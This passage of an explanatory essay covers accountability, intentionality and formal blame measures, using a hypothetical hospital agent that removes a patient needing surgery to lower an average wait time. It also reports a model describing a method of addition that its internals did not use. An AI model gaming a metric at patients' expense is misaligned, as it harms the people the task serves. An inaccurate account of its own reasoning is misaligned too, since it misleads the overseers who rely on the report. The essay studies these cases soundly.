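Now suppose Vera complains that she sent a ballot and never got a receipt. Maybe the server ignored her, or maybe she never voted and wants to discredit the election. If the judge believed every such complaint, a lying voter could get an honest server blamed. The judge can therefore say only dis(Vera) ∨ dis(server), where ∨ means "or". Even this assumes that the network never loses messages, since otherwise both might be honest.

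The judge has to meet two conditions:

- **Fairness:** every verdict must be true, so the judge never blames a participant who followed the rules.
- **Completeness:** whenever the protocol fails in one of the ways specified in advance, the judge must state a verdict at least as strong as the one specified for that failure.

It is hard to design a protocol that leaves enough evidence for a judge to be both fair and complete. A judge could be fair just by never blaming anyone, or complete by always blaming everyone. When Küsters and colleagues applied their definition to existing protocols for contract signing, voting and auctions, they found one that was unusable in practice and proposed a repair.

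Verdicts also vary in strength. Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022), in *AUC*, use "individual accountability" for the strongest level, at which everyone the judge names has misbehaved. At a weaker level, the judge can only name a group with at least one guilty member, as in Vera's second complaint. Real voting protocols have this problem. *Dispute Resolution in Voting* (2020) describes an analysis in which accountability did not guarantee a clear verdict when a voter claimed that the system had recorded a ballot incorrectly. The judge can avoid the problem by ignoring claims about missing confirmations, but then a dishonest server may escape blame by withholding confirmations.

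A fair judge can still blame a participant that did not cause the problem. Suppose a second server breaks the rules by publishing its list a minute late. Blaming it is fair, but the delay had nothing to do with Vera's missing ballot. In *Programs as Actual Causes*, Datta and colleagues (2015) pointed out that Küsters and colleagues wanted to avoid such irrelevant verdicts but had not formally defined them. Later definitions use causation to do this.

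Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, apply a causal definition to the certificates that browsers use to check whether a website is genuine. Companies that issue certificates must enter them in public logs so that others can spot false ones. The definition requires the protocol to identify, for each violation, every minimal set of parties whose rule-breaking caused it, and nobody else. Treitz and Künnemann proved that the basic scheme achieves this only if the logs are honest, because a log can promise to include a certificate and then leave it out. An extension used in Chrome, in which a Google-run monitor checks whether logs have kept their promises, removes the need for this assumption.

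These definitions mostly end with the verdict and leave out punishment. Treitz and Künnemann expressly place punishment outside the protocol. Graf, Küsters and colleagues, in *Accountable Bulletin Boards*, hope that the threat of penalties will keep participants honest, but acknowledge that it may not if the penalties are too small. Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, in *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability*, offered a rival definition, which Datta and colleagues describe in *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) as linking a violation to its punishment. Computer scientists, like political scientists, therefore disagree about whether sanctions belong in the definition.

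### Nissenbaum's four barriers

A protocol has a fixed list of participants and written rules for each, but most organisations that build or use software are much less orderly. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that accountability was eroding in societies that depended on computers. She used the word to mean something close to answerability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts her among the writers who wanted to look beyond who must pay for a harm.

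Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability. The problem of many hands is that when many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The problem of bugs is that developers can excuse a failure by saying that all software has errors. People can also make the computer a scapegoat, blaming it as if it were a moral agent. Finally, companies can own software without accepting liability for it, for example by disclaiming it in terms of service that customers accept with a click.

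The problem of many hands is older than computers. Bovens described organisations where decisions pass through so many people, and staff leave so soon, that the organisation's conduct can result from traditions and decisions that can no longer be attributed to anyone. He set out four ways a forum can respond. It can treat the whole organisation as a single actor, as courts often do. It can summon the person at the top, who takes the blame in public and questions subordinates later. It can hold any member accountable for everything the organisation did, which Bovens thought hard to justify outside small groups such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, as medical tribunals do. He considered this last approach the most morally adequate, but it also needs the most information about who did what.

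Cooper and colleagues (2022) returned to the four barriers a generation later in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* and found that professional standards, better management and civil law had weakened but not removed them. They also tried to combine Nissenbaum's moral approach with the relation between actor and forum, but argued that the barriers make this hard for systems that learn from data.

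Machine learning makes it even harder to hold anyone accountable. One company may collect the data, another may train a general model on it, and a third may adapt the model for hospitals. The excuse about bugs also becomes more tempting, because a statistical model will get some cases wrong even if its code is correct. A developer can then describe a harmful mistake as part of the expected error rate, which may be true, but someone still decided that the rate was acceptable.

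Maranke Wieringa applied Bovens's definition in a survey of research on algorithmic accountability, which Kacianka and Pretschner summarize. She found that the term usually refers to the same relation between actor and forum, but with the actor explaining or justifying an algorithmic system. Her examples included software that looks for fraudulent claims for social benefits. On this approach, an official can be the actor who explains the software, so the forum does not need to question the software itself.

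An earlier review by Kacianka and others found that computer scientists often build something and call it accountability without relying on any definition. Kacianka and Pretschner, computer scientists themselves, still don't think the field should settle on a single definition. All the definitions they compared involve causation, so they suggest drawing a causal model of a system and using it to work out what the system must record to satisfy whichever definition its designers choose.

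### What a perfect log leaves out

In the waiting-list case, the log traces each step to whoever or whatever took it, as long as the clerk had their own login. The hospital then has technical accountability of the kind NIST describes. But if the hospital refuses to meet the patient's family, and no court or inspector takes up the case, nobody has to explain the death, nobody can question the hospital, and it will face no consequences. The hospital is then not accountable by Bovens's definition.

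Sending the family a copy of the log would make the hospital more transparent but would not change this verdict. The log contains no justification for the removal, and having a copy would not give the family a chance to ask why anyone thought the average was a sensible target.

More surprisingly, a fair judge using the formal definitions might have to blame nobody. The agent broke no rule by removing patients, because nobody had prohibited it. The clerk may not have broken one either, if the job was simply to approve the daily batch. If the hospital had required a doctor's signature for every removal, and told the clerk to reject any removal without one, both the agent and the clerk would have broken the rules. On a causal definition, the judge would blame them together, because the patient would have stayed on the list if either had complied. The family may want to ask whether the managers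 wrote bad rules, but in neither case could the judge blame the managers for that unless some further rule told them what to write.

Engineers can reply that traceability comes first, because a forum must reconstruct conduct before it can judge it. Bovens gives this reply some support by calling open government and freedom of information very important prerequisites for accountability. Without the log, the clerk could deny having approved the removal, the vendor could claim that a staff member had deleted the patient by mistake, and an inquiry might never find out who was telling the truth.

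The reply is right that forums need evidence, but it goes too far if it means that they must always trace each action to a particular entity. Bovens's four strategies show that the evidence needed depends on who is being held to account. A tribunal that judges individuals by their own contributions needs something like the log. A court that treats the hospital as a single actor may need to know only that the patient was on the list, needed surgery and came off the list without getting it. Even if a hospital kept no log, an inquiry could summon its director. "We don't know how it happened" would be a terrible answer, but the director would still have to give it, and the inquiry could condemn the hospital for not knowing.

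Precise records can also mislead a forum. Kacianka and Pretschner observe that investigators often blame "pilot error" for accidents that came from a complicated interaction between people and machines. The clerk is in a similar position, as the last person in the log and the easiest to blame. Investigators who read only the log might stop at the clerk. To get further, they would have to ask how many changes were in the batch, how long the clerk had to check them, and who decided that one clerk was enough. The log as described would show at most the number of changes, so someone from the hospital would have to answer the other questions.

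## Does "intentionality" mean being about something or acting on purpose, and do machines have either?

"Intentionality" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In the philosophy of mind, it usually means the way a mental state or symbol is about something. A memory of Paris is about Paris, and so is the word "Paris" on a train ticket. In everyday English, doing something intentionally means doing it on purpose. Moor wrote that full ethical agents have intentionality, and either meaning would fit.

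The technical meaning comes from the philosopher Franz Brentano, who in 1874 revived a medieval term for the way thoughts are directed at objects. He held that every mental state has this feature and that nothing physical does. The objects need not exist, since a child can be afraid of a ghost. This makes aboutness hard to explain as an ordinary physical relation, which requires both things to exist.

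The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote a 1957 book about intention, the purpose or plan with which someone does something. One of her examples shows how being about something differs from acting on purpose. A man shops with a shopping list while a detective follows him and lists everything he puts in his basket. Both lists are about the same groceries. If a list and the basket don't match, the detective corrects his list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket (Thompson, 1998, *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*). Beliefs are like the detective's list and intentions are like the shopper's, so a belief is about something without being a purpose.

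Intentions seem to have to be about something, at least if they are mental states, because an intention to buy butter has to be about buying butter. But a state can be about something without being an intention, so evidence that a language model represents Paris is not evidence that it is trying to do anything. Likewise, showing that a program has no purposes doesn't show that its words are meaningless.

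### Searle's room and Dennett's stance

The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that running a program could never by itself give a computer aboutness. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching some characters with others, and he follows them to pass characters back out. The people outside call the rules a program and the characters he returns answers to their questions. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any of the Chinese.

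Searle reasoned that if the man does not understand Chinese just by following the right program, then no computer does either, because a computer has nothing relevant that the man lacks. The rules deal only with the shapes of the symbols, and Searle thought that manipulating shapes could never produce meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he restated the conclusion in 2010 to cover consciousness as well as aboutness. He did not rule out artificial minds, but he held that one would have to duplicate the causal powers by which brains produce aboutness.

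Critics replied that the man is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, making him the whole system, and still not know what any of the characters meant. This is a good answer to the claim that adding written rules and a room to the man could produce understanding. However, it assumes that the man would know if anything in his head understood Chinese. If the memorised rules could support a second mind, that mind might understand Chinese without the man knowing.

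Searle also distinguished between original and derived aboutness. The ink on a train ticket is about Paris only because people use it that way, so its aboutness derives from what they think and mean. A traveller's thought about Paris has original aboutness because nobody needs to interpret it. In Searle's view, whatever a computer stores or prints has only derived aboutness.

Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, denied any such distinction. Someone playing against a chess program could try to work out its next move from its circuits, but it is far easier to suppose that it wants to win and will choose a sensible move. Dennett called this second approach the intentional stance. He thought that any system whose behaviour people can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them. He saw no sharp line between a very simple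 case, such as a thermostat, and a very rich one, such as a person.

One of Dennett's examples was a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts its coin detector into a certain state, and if a worthless disc does the same, the machine has made a mistake. Suppose the machine is moved to Panama, where a local coin of the same size produces the same state. Once the owners have chosen the machine for that coin, accepting one is no longer a mistake. The state is now about a different coin, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Searle would accept this, since the owners supply the meaning. But Dennett argued that human aboutness is derived too, because evolution shaped the states of our brains to do certain jobs.

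Searle's best reply is that evolution has no purposes. A ticket gets its meaning from people who mean something by it, but natural selection doesn't mean anything, so it can't give meaning to anything else. He could also object that if a system has beliefs only when someone interprets it as having them, the interpreter must already have beliefs. Dennett's answer to this objection was that the patterns that make a system predictable exist whether or not anyone notices them.

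Dennett's position is strongest on mistakes. A heart can malfunction even though nobody designed it, so some standards of success do not need a designer. If aboutness requires only a standard by which a state can be wrong, then evolution, and perhaps training, could supply one. Searle believed that aboutness requires more, and no example about coins could show that he was wrong.

### Are a language model's words about anything?

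A language model learns mostly from text, so it may seem to be in the same position as the man in Searle's Chinese room, although nobody writes its rules. Training adjusts the model until it predicts text well, and the model comes to represent words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) asked how these vectors could be about anything in the world if the model has been trained only on text.

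People use "grounding" to mean several things. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) explains the contrast that matters most here. Relational grounding concerns how representations are related to one another, while referential grounding connects them to things outside the model. Relational grounding alone might not be enough to settle what a representation is about. For example, a street plan without names could fit two towns equally well, so its lines alone would not settle which town it showed.

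Coelho Mollo and Millière argued that some language models have referential grounding because they have the right kind of causal history. Their best candidates are models fine-tuned with human feedback, a process in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the raters prefer true answers, the model's success depends partly on how the world is. They also argued that giving a model a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this grounding.

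This argument contradicts Searle less directly than it might seem to, because he denied that a program is enough by itself for intentionality, and Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on where the program came from. On their view, a model could be grounded while an identical program produced by accident was not. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points out that they did not take a position on whether language models understand anything or have mental states.

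Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions about the words a model produces. Grindrod argued that a model's words are about things in the world, using Ruth Millikan's theory that words get their aboutness from the jobs they do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that even if this is true, it gives no reason to attribute mental properties to the model. The objection is fair, because a sentence can have a meaning its speaker did not intend. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses cases in which a doctor accidentally says something they did not mean. If the doctor states the wrong dose, a nurse still hears a meaningful sentence, even though it does not express what the doctor was thinking.

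Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further. Their "Whole Hog Thesis" is that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that knows, wants and wonders about things. They think that philosophers have built assumptions about human beings into their theories of language and mind, and that these theories need revising. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* agrees about the assumptions but argues that Cappelen and Dever leave important questions unexplored. Dropping such an assumption from a theory of belief removes one reason to deny that a chatbot has beliefs, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has any.

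In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) separated the question of aboutness from the question of whether a model can want or intend something. They first assessed language models against the main philosophical theories of representation, including theories based on information, causes, structure and function, and argued that the models meet key conditions of each. They then asked whether the models have stable dispositions to act, which they considered necessary for beliefs, desires and intentions. They found some favourable evidence, particularly from games, but judged it inconclusive.

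*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) finds good reasons to attribute beliefs and desires to many AI systems. It defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved or as a ranking of such states. It also quotes Levinstein and Herrmann's suggestion that a language model might develop beliefs because they help it predict text. The definitions are so broad that the paper's conclusion is fairly easy to reach. Someone who thinks that wanting something involves feeling its absence will reject the definition of desire, whatever the evidence about a model's behaviour.

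### What is an intention?

Anscombe thought that people act intentionally when the question "Why?", meaning "for what reason?", applies to what they are doing. Suppose someone asks a man why he is pumping water. The question applies if he answers "to fill the tank", but not if he answers "I didn't realise I was pumping", which shows that he was not pumping intentionally. It also does not apply if he answers "because a nerve made my arm move", which gives a cause rather than his reason. Anscombe also believed that people know what they are doing intentionally without watching themselves do it.

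The same action can be intentional under one description and not under another. A man may intentionally pump water and, without knowing it, wear out his shoes by doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a harder case in which a man is paid to pump water into a house and continues after realising that the water is poisoned. He poisons the people inside intentionally, even though he neither wants nor plans to harm them. A person can therefore do something intentionally without intending to do it.

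Michael Bratman was more interested in intentions for the future. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to visit her sister in Leeds on Friday. She stops weighing up whether to go, starts looking at trains, and turns down a dinner in London on Friday evening. According to Bratman, an intention, unlike a desire, settles what to do. It controls conduct, resists being reconsidered without good reason, and is a starting point for reasoning about means, such as which train to catch. People's intentions should also be consistent with one another and with what they believe. The woman therefore can't sensibly intend to be in both Leeds and London on Friday evening, even if she wants to be.

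The usual objection to Bratman is that people do many things on purpose without planning them. Someone who sees a friend across the street may wave without having planned to. Bratman accepted that an action could be intentional without an intention in his sense, so a machine that fails his conditions might still do things on purpose. His conditions are still useful when applied to machines because they concern what a state does, which researchers can sometimes test by changing the state and observing what happens.

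### Does a model that plans a rhyme intend it?

In the best-known test of this kind, reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet. They supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A language model produces text one small piece at a time, so it might have written the second line without planning ahead and chosen a rhyme only when it reached the end.

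To find out, the researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity they can link to a concept. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They then suppressed these features and added one for "green", taken from a different poem. The final word changed, but only when they intervened at the line break. When they added the feature for "green" or "rabbit" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

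The words leading up to the rhyme changed too. The "rabbit" features had helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different kind of line that could end in "habit". In another poem, a line about "the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". If the model had been improvising, changing the planned ending should not have affected the middle of the line. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

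In 2026 a second team at Anthropic repeated the analysis on a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model to describe its internal activity in words and another to turn the description back into activity. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activity and added the difference to the model's own. One resulting line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The change worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat". According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), these descriptions can be wrong,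 so the successful edits are better evidence of a plan than the description was.

Results from smaller models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 openly available models. To push a model towards a new rhyme, the researchers calculated the average difference between its activity on lines with the old rhyme and lines with the new one, then added this difference to its activity at the end of the first line. One model's second line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers also deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. It produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have made that rhyme more likely.

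Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, were more sceptical. They pointed out that predicting a future word from a model's activity doesn't show that the model is planning, since a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 is also predictable but doesn't plan. They counted a model as planning only if its representation of a future word caused it both to produce that word and to write a context that suits it. Their largest model passed a simple version of this test. When it was about to describe someone who handles financial records, activity for "accountant" helped it to choose "an" instead of "a". In couplets, changing the larger models' rhyme features often changed the rhyme, but the new words in the middle of the line did not make the new rhyme easier to reach.

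Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no sign of a plan at the line break in four small models. When he added a rhyme word there, it usually became the first word of the next line and did not change the rhyme. Replacing all of the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. He thought this limited the original finding but did not refute it. Maar and colleagues' results suggest one reason for the difference. All their models responded to changes at the last word of the first line, but only a few responded strongly to changes at the line break, so a small model might keep rhyme information somewhere that Jacopin did not alter. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise found that rhyme information at the line break appears as models get larger.

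The rabbit plan meets Bratman's first condition reasonably well, since changing it changes what the model writes. It partly meets the condition about means, because the planned word "rabbit" helps produce the phrase that leads up to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers broader support by reporting that language models keep a small set of representations available for many kinds of internal reasoning, including concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. A plan would need roughly this kind of availability to guide a search for means, although being available for reasoning doesn't make a concept a plan.

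There is much less evidence that the plan resists reconsideration. The activity at the line break stays the same while the model writes the rest of the line, but only because later words cannot change the activity at earlier ones in these models. A better test, which none of these experiments ran, would give the model a weak or strong reason to change its rhyme halfway through the line and check whether it kept the old plan only when the reason was weak.

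It is also unclear whether the model had settled on a word. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, which looks more like a shortlist than a decision. Neither "green" nor "mouse" rhymes with "grab it", and someone who intended to write a rhyming couplet should have noticed that ending on "mouse" conflicted with that intention. It may be unfair to expect this of a model whose activity experimenters have just altered, but the experiments are better evidence of control than of consistency. They also show planning over only a single line of verse, which is less than Bratman meant by an intention.

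Anscombe's test faces the problem Brophy raised, that a model's explanation need not match the process that produced its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and then asked how it had got the answer. It described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. But in its internal activity, one process estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. If people know what they are doing intentionally without observing themselves, the model's explanation was not knowledge of that kind. It had probably learned how people explain addition separately from learning how to add.

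### What did the waiting-list agent mean to do?

The entries on the hospital's waiting list are about patients. On Searle's view, this is only because the staff use them to keep track of patients, and the software handles them as the man in the room handles Chinese characters, without understanding them. Dennett would say that the agent wants a lower average and believes that complicated cases raise it, because this predicts what it will do with the next complicated case. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a similar definition by Robert Stalnaker, on which to desire something is to tend to act in ways that would help bring it about if one's beliefs were correct. The agent fits this definition because it acts in ways that would lower the average if its records were correct.

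Even if the agent has states that are about something, they may not be about patients. Suppose the hospital gave it the same figures but labelled them as parcels in a warehouse. If it removed the same entries by the same calculation, its behaviour didn't depend on the entries standing for people. An agent built on a language model might behave differently, because its training would have connected surgery with pain and death. That could make the removal look worse. A storm can't disregard a patient, because it can't represent one, but software that represented a patient's need for surgery and removed the patient anyway would come closer to the indifference people resent.

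The agent removed the patient to lower the average, but that doesn't show that it meant to leave anyone without surgery. The loss of surgery might have been a side effect the agent represented, like the poison in the water, or it might have played no part in the agent's calculation.

Anscombe's question gives clearer results for the people. If asked why they removed the patient, the clerk can honestly say they didn't know they were removing anyone. The clerk intentionally approved the batch but did not intentionally remove the patient. A manager who knew that the agent was dropping patients who needed surgery, and left it running because the figures looked good, would be more like the man at the pump. Even if the manager never wanted anyone to come to harm, they would still have intentionally left those patients without surgery.

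Whether the agent had an intention in Bratman's sense depends on how it works. If a doctor noticed the removal and put the patient back on the list, an agent that starts from scratch every night would remove the patient again only because it had repeated the same calculation, though this might look like determination. An agent whose plan lasted from one day to the next might look for another way to reach its target, perhaps by reclassifying the patient, and would avoid booking an operating theatre for someone it was about to remove. The log contains a single removal, which either kind of agent could have made.

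## Can intention, blame and responsibility be calculated?

Researchers have tried to define intention, blame and responsibility precisely enough to calculate them. Some treat an intention as a goal that a program keeps until certain conditions are met. Others build a model of cause and effect and work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The answers can be exact, but people first have to choose the inputs, such as which actions were possible and how likely each outcome was.

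### Programs with beliefs, desires and intentions

*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines an intention as a goal that an agent has chosen and is committed to. The commitment consists of rules about when the agent can drop the goal. Under the strictest kind, called fanatical commitment, the agent keeps the goal until it believes that it has achieved it or never can. Under looser rules, whether the agent keeps the goal can also depend on its other beliefs and goals.

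Suppose a woman intends to be in Leeds on Friday because her sister lives there, then learns her sister has moved to York. If her commitment is fanatical, she still goes to Leeds, because she can still get there. If her commitment depends on her sister living there, she can cancel. Cohen and Levesque wanted their rules to reproduce the roles that Bratman gave to intentions in human planning.

The computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff helped turn this idea into working programs, known as belief-desire-intention (BDI) systems. Beliefs are the program's information about the world, desires are goals it might pursue, and intentions are plans it has committed to. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) set out a logic for such agents. Rao and Georgeff (1995) made simplifying assumptions and gave up some of what the logic could express to get a practical program.

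Their main example was OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, which put landing aircraft in order and gave each a landing time. According to Peter Stone's lecture slides, it ran 70 to 80 agents at a time, one for each aircraft and others for jobs such as modelling the wind. The system kept to a schedule until it was complete or became impossible, which is more or less Cohen and Levesque's strictest rule.

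An investigator can find out what a BDI system intends by reading the plans stored in its memory. If the waiting-list agent worked this way, its memory might contain a plan to remove a patient in order to lower the average wait. The agent might also keep its goal for a very long time, because the instruction to cut the average wait doesn't say how low is low enough.

This method works only because a programmer has already decided which part of the memory to call "intentions". *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) points out that BDI theories usually treat intention as a basic notion and are hard to combine with systems that learn from data. No part of a language model is labelled "intentions", so researchers have to infer what, if anything, it intends.

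### Degrees of responsibility

Many later definitions use causal models, which are lists of variables with equations that give each variable's value from the values of others. A simple model of the waiting-list case has one variable for whether the agent removes the patient, one for whether the clerk approves the removal, and one for whether the patient dies. If the patient is certain to die without surgery and certain to live with it, the equation is that the patient dies when the other two are both "yes". To find out what would have happened if the clerk had refused, we set the approval to "no" and apply the equation, which shows that the patient lives.

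A simple test counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, but the test fails when something else would have produced the same outcome. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so by the simple test her throw was not a cause. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl revised the test by holding some facts fixed while changing others. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so the revised test counts her throw as a cause.

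*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) uses this idea to measure responsibility by degrees. An action's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the action decisive. If the action was not a cause of the outcome, its degree is 0.

Suppose Mr B wins an election 11–0. No voter could have changed the result alone. But if five of the others had voted for his opponent, the result would have been 6–5, and any one of his remaining voters could then have changed it. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If Mr B wins 6–5, each of the six people who voted for him could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The five who voted against him have a degree of 0.

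These numbers are not shares of a fixed total, since they add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 vote and to 6 in the 6–5 vote. They can also be the same in cases that seem to differ in ways that matter. The only voter in a 1–0 election has a degree of 1, and so does each of the 100 majority voters in a 100–99 election, although those 100 may well feel that they share the responsibility.

In the simple model of the waiting-list case, the removal and the approval both have a degree of 1, since stopping either would have saved the patient. Suppose instead that two clerks approved and that either approval was enough. The removal still has a degree of 1, but each clerk's approval now has a degree of only 1/2, even though the original clerk did the same thing. Each additional clerk who approved would lower that degree further. Chockler and Halpern noticed that their measure conflicts with a standard principle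 of American tort law, under which a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink just because someone else also caused the injury.

The measure makes more sense in engineering. If a component has a degree of 1 for a system's success, the system depends on it completely, whereas a degree of 1/3 means the system can survive two failures. Chockler and Halpern suggested that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions, which they thought a moral judgment would need.

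They did take beliefs into account in a separate measure, the degree of blame. This is the degree of responsibility an agent could expect to have, given what it believed before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks he is as likely as any other to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

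### How blameworthy is the waiting-list agent?

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) bases blameworthiness on how much an agent could have lowered the chance of a bad outcome by acting otherwise. This reduction, δ, is the probability of the outcome given what the agent did minus its probability given an alternative action. If the alternative would have made the outcome more likely, δ is set to 0.

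Suppose the waiting-list agent estimates that the patient has a 0.10 chance of dying if it removes them from the list and a 0.02 chance if it doesn't. Then δ = 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. If there are several alternatives, the agent's blameworthiness is the highest value that any of them gives. For example, if the agent could have alerted a doctor at no extra cost, and estimated that this would reduce the chance of death to 0.01, its blameworthiness would be 0.09.

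The agent may also deserve a discount if the alternative was costly. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagined that Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob did nothing and Tom died. Here δ is 1, the highest it can be, but most people would not blame Bob. The full formula is therefore:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

The extra cost is the cost of the alternative minus the cost of what the agent did, or 0 if the difference is negative. N is larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less the extra cost matters. Suppose leaving the patient on the list would have cost the agent 30 units more than removing them. If N is 120, the discount reduces the agent's blameworthiness from 0.08 to 0.06. If N is 40, blameworthiness falls to 0.02.

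The theory does not fix N, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledged that the size of the discount is somewhat subjective. Which costs to include is also partly up to whoever builds the model. The vendor might want to include the cost of missing the target, which would make the agent look less blameworthy because someone had given it a bad target.

Judging an agent by its own probabilities can be too lenient. A drunk driver may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely, and a lazy doctor may not know about a drug's side effects because he never read the warnings. Here Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities that the person should have had. This is fairly easy to apply to the doctor, whose job includes reading the warnings. It is harder to say what the waiting-list agent should have believed. If it never estimated anyone's chance of dying, we could supply the estimates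 that a well-tested product would have made, but the resulting number might measure the vendor's failure more than the agent's.

### Did the agent intend the death?

An agent can be blameworthy in this sense for something it did not intend. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. Before any discount for cost, a woman who diverts it has a blameworthiness of 1 for the man's death, because he would have lived if she had done nothing. But she was trying to save the five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore defined intention separately.

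Roughly, on their definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. To test this, we hold the outcome fixed as the action would have left it, then check whether some other action becomes at least as good for the agent. This requires knowing the agent's preferences and assuming that it always chooses the action it expects to satisfy them best.

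Suppose the waiting-list agent's only goal is to lower the average, apart from a slight preference for saving computing time. If the average were going to fall by the same amount anyway, the agent would have no reason to remove the patient, so it intended to lower the average. If the patient were going to come off the list anyway, the agent would again have no reason to act, so it also intended the removal. But if the patient's chance of dying were the same whatever the agent did, removing them would still lower the average and the agent would still do it. By this test, it did not intend the patient's death.

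The full definition has further conditions for harder cases. Suppose Louis wants to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and would plant a bomb to kill either of them. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. The basic idea would imply that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if they were all certain to happen anyway, which here includes both deaths.

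In another case, a surgeon performs a dangerous operation to save a patient with lung cancer, and the patient dies. The surgeon did intend to affect whether the patient lived. Under the definition, only the possible outcome that the agent most prefers counts as intended, so that the surgeon is not said to have intended the death.

The choice of variables can also change the verdict. In a variant of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main one, and only hitting the man will stop the trolley. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the woman who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, she intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner thought the single variable would suit someone who could not imagine hitting the man without killing him. The waiting-list agent gives the patient only a 0.10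 chance of dying after removal, so it distinguishes removal from death, and the model should have a separate variable for each.

What a person intended also depends on which alternatives we consider. Suppose a man can either save George, or save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, and he saves George. If we compare this only with doing nothing, he intended to save George. If we also compare it with saving Tom and Jim, he intended to protect his shoes as well.

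The verdict on the death doesn't mean the agent caused it by accident. The man at the pump in the previous section would have gone on pumping even if the poison had harmed nobody, so by this definition he did not intend to poison anyone, although he poisoned people intentionally. Ward and colleagues likewise aimed to define only direct intent, in which the agent wants the outcome for its own sake or as a means to something else. Their example of indirect intent is someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money and kills the people on board as a side effect.

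### Where the definitions fail

Suppose the clerk was certain that somebody else would have approved the batch otherwise. The patient's chance of dying was then the same either way, so the clerk's blameworthiness is 0. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, found this kind of result unacceptable. In his example, two assassins shoot the same victim, each certain that the other will shoot. Neither can change the victim's chance of dying, so on this reasoning nobody would be responsible for the killing.

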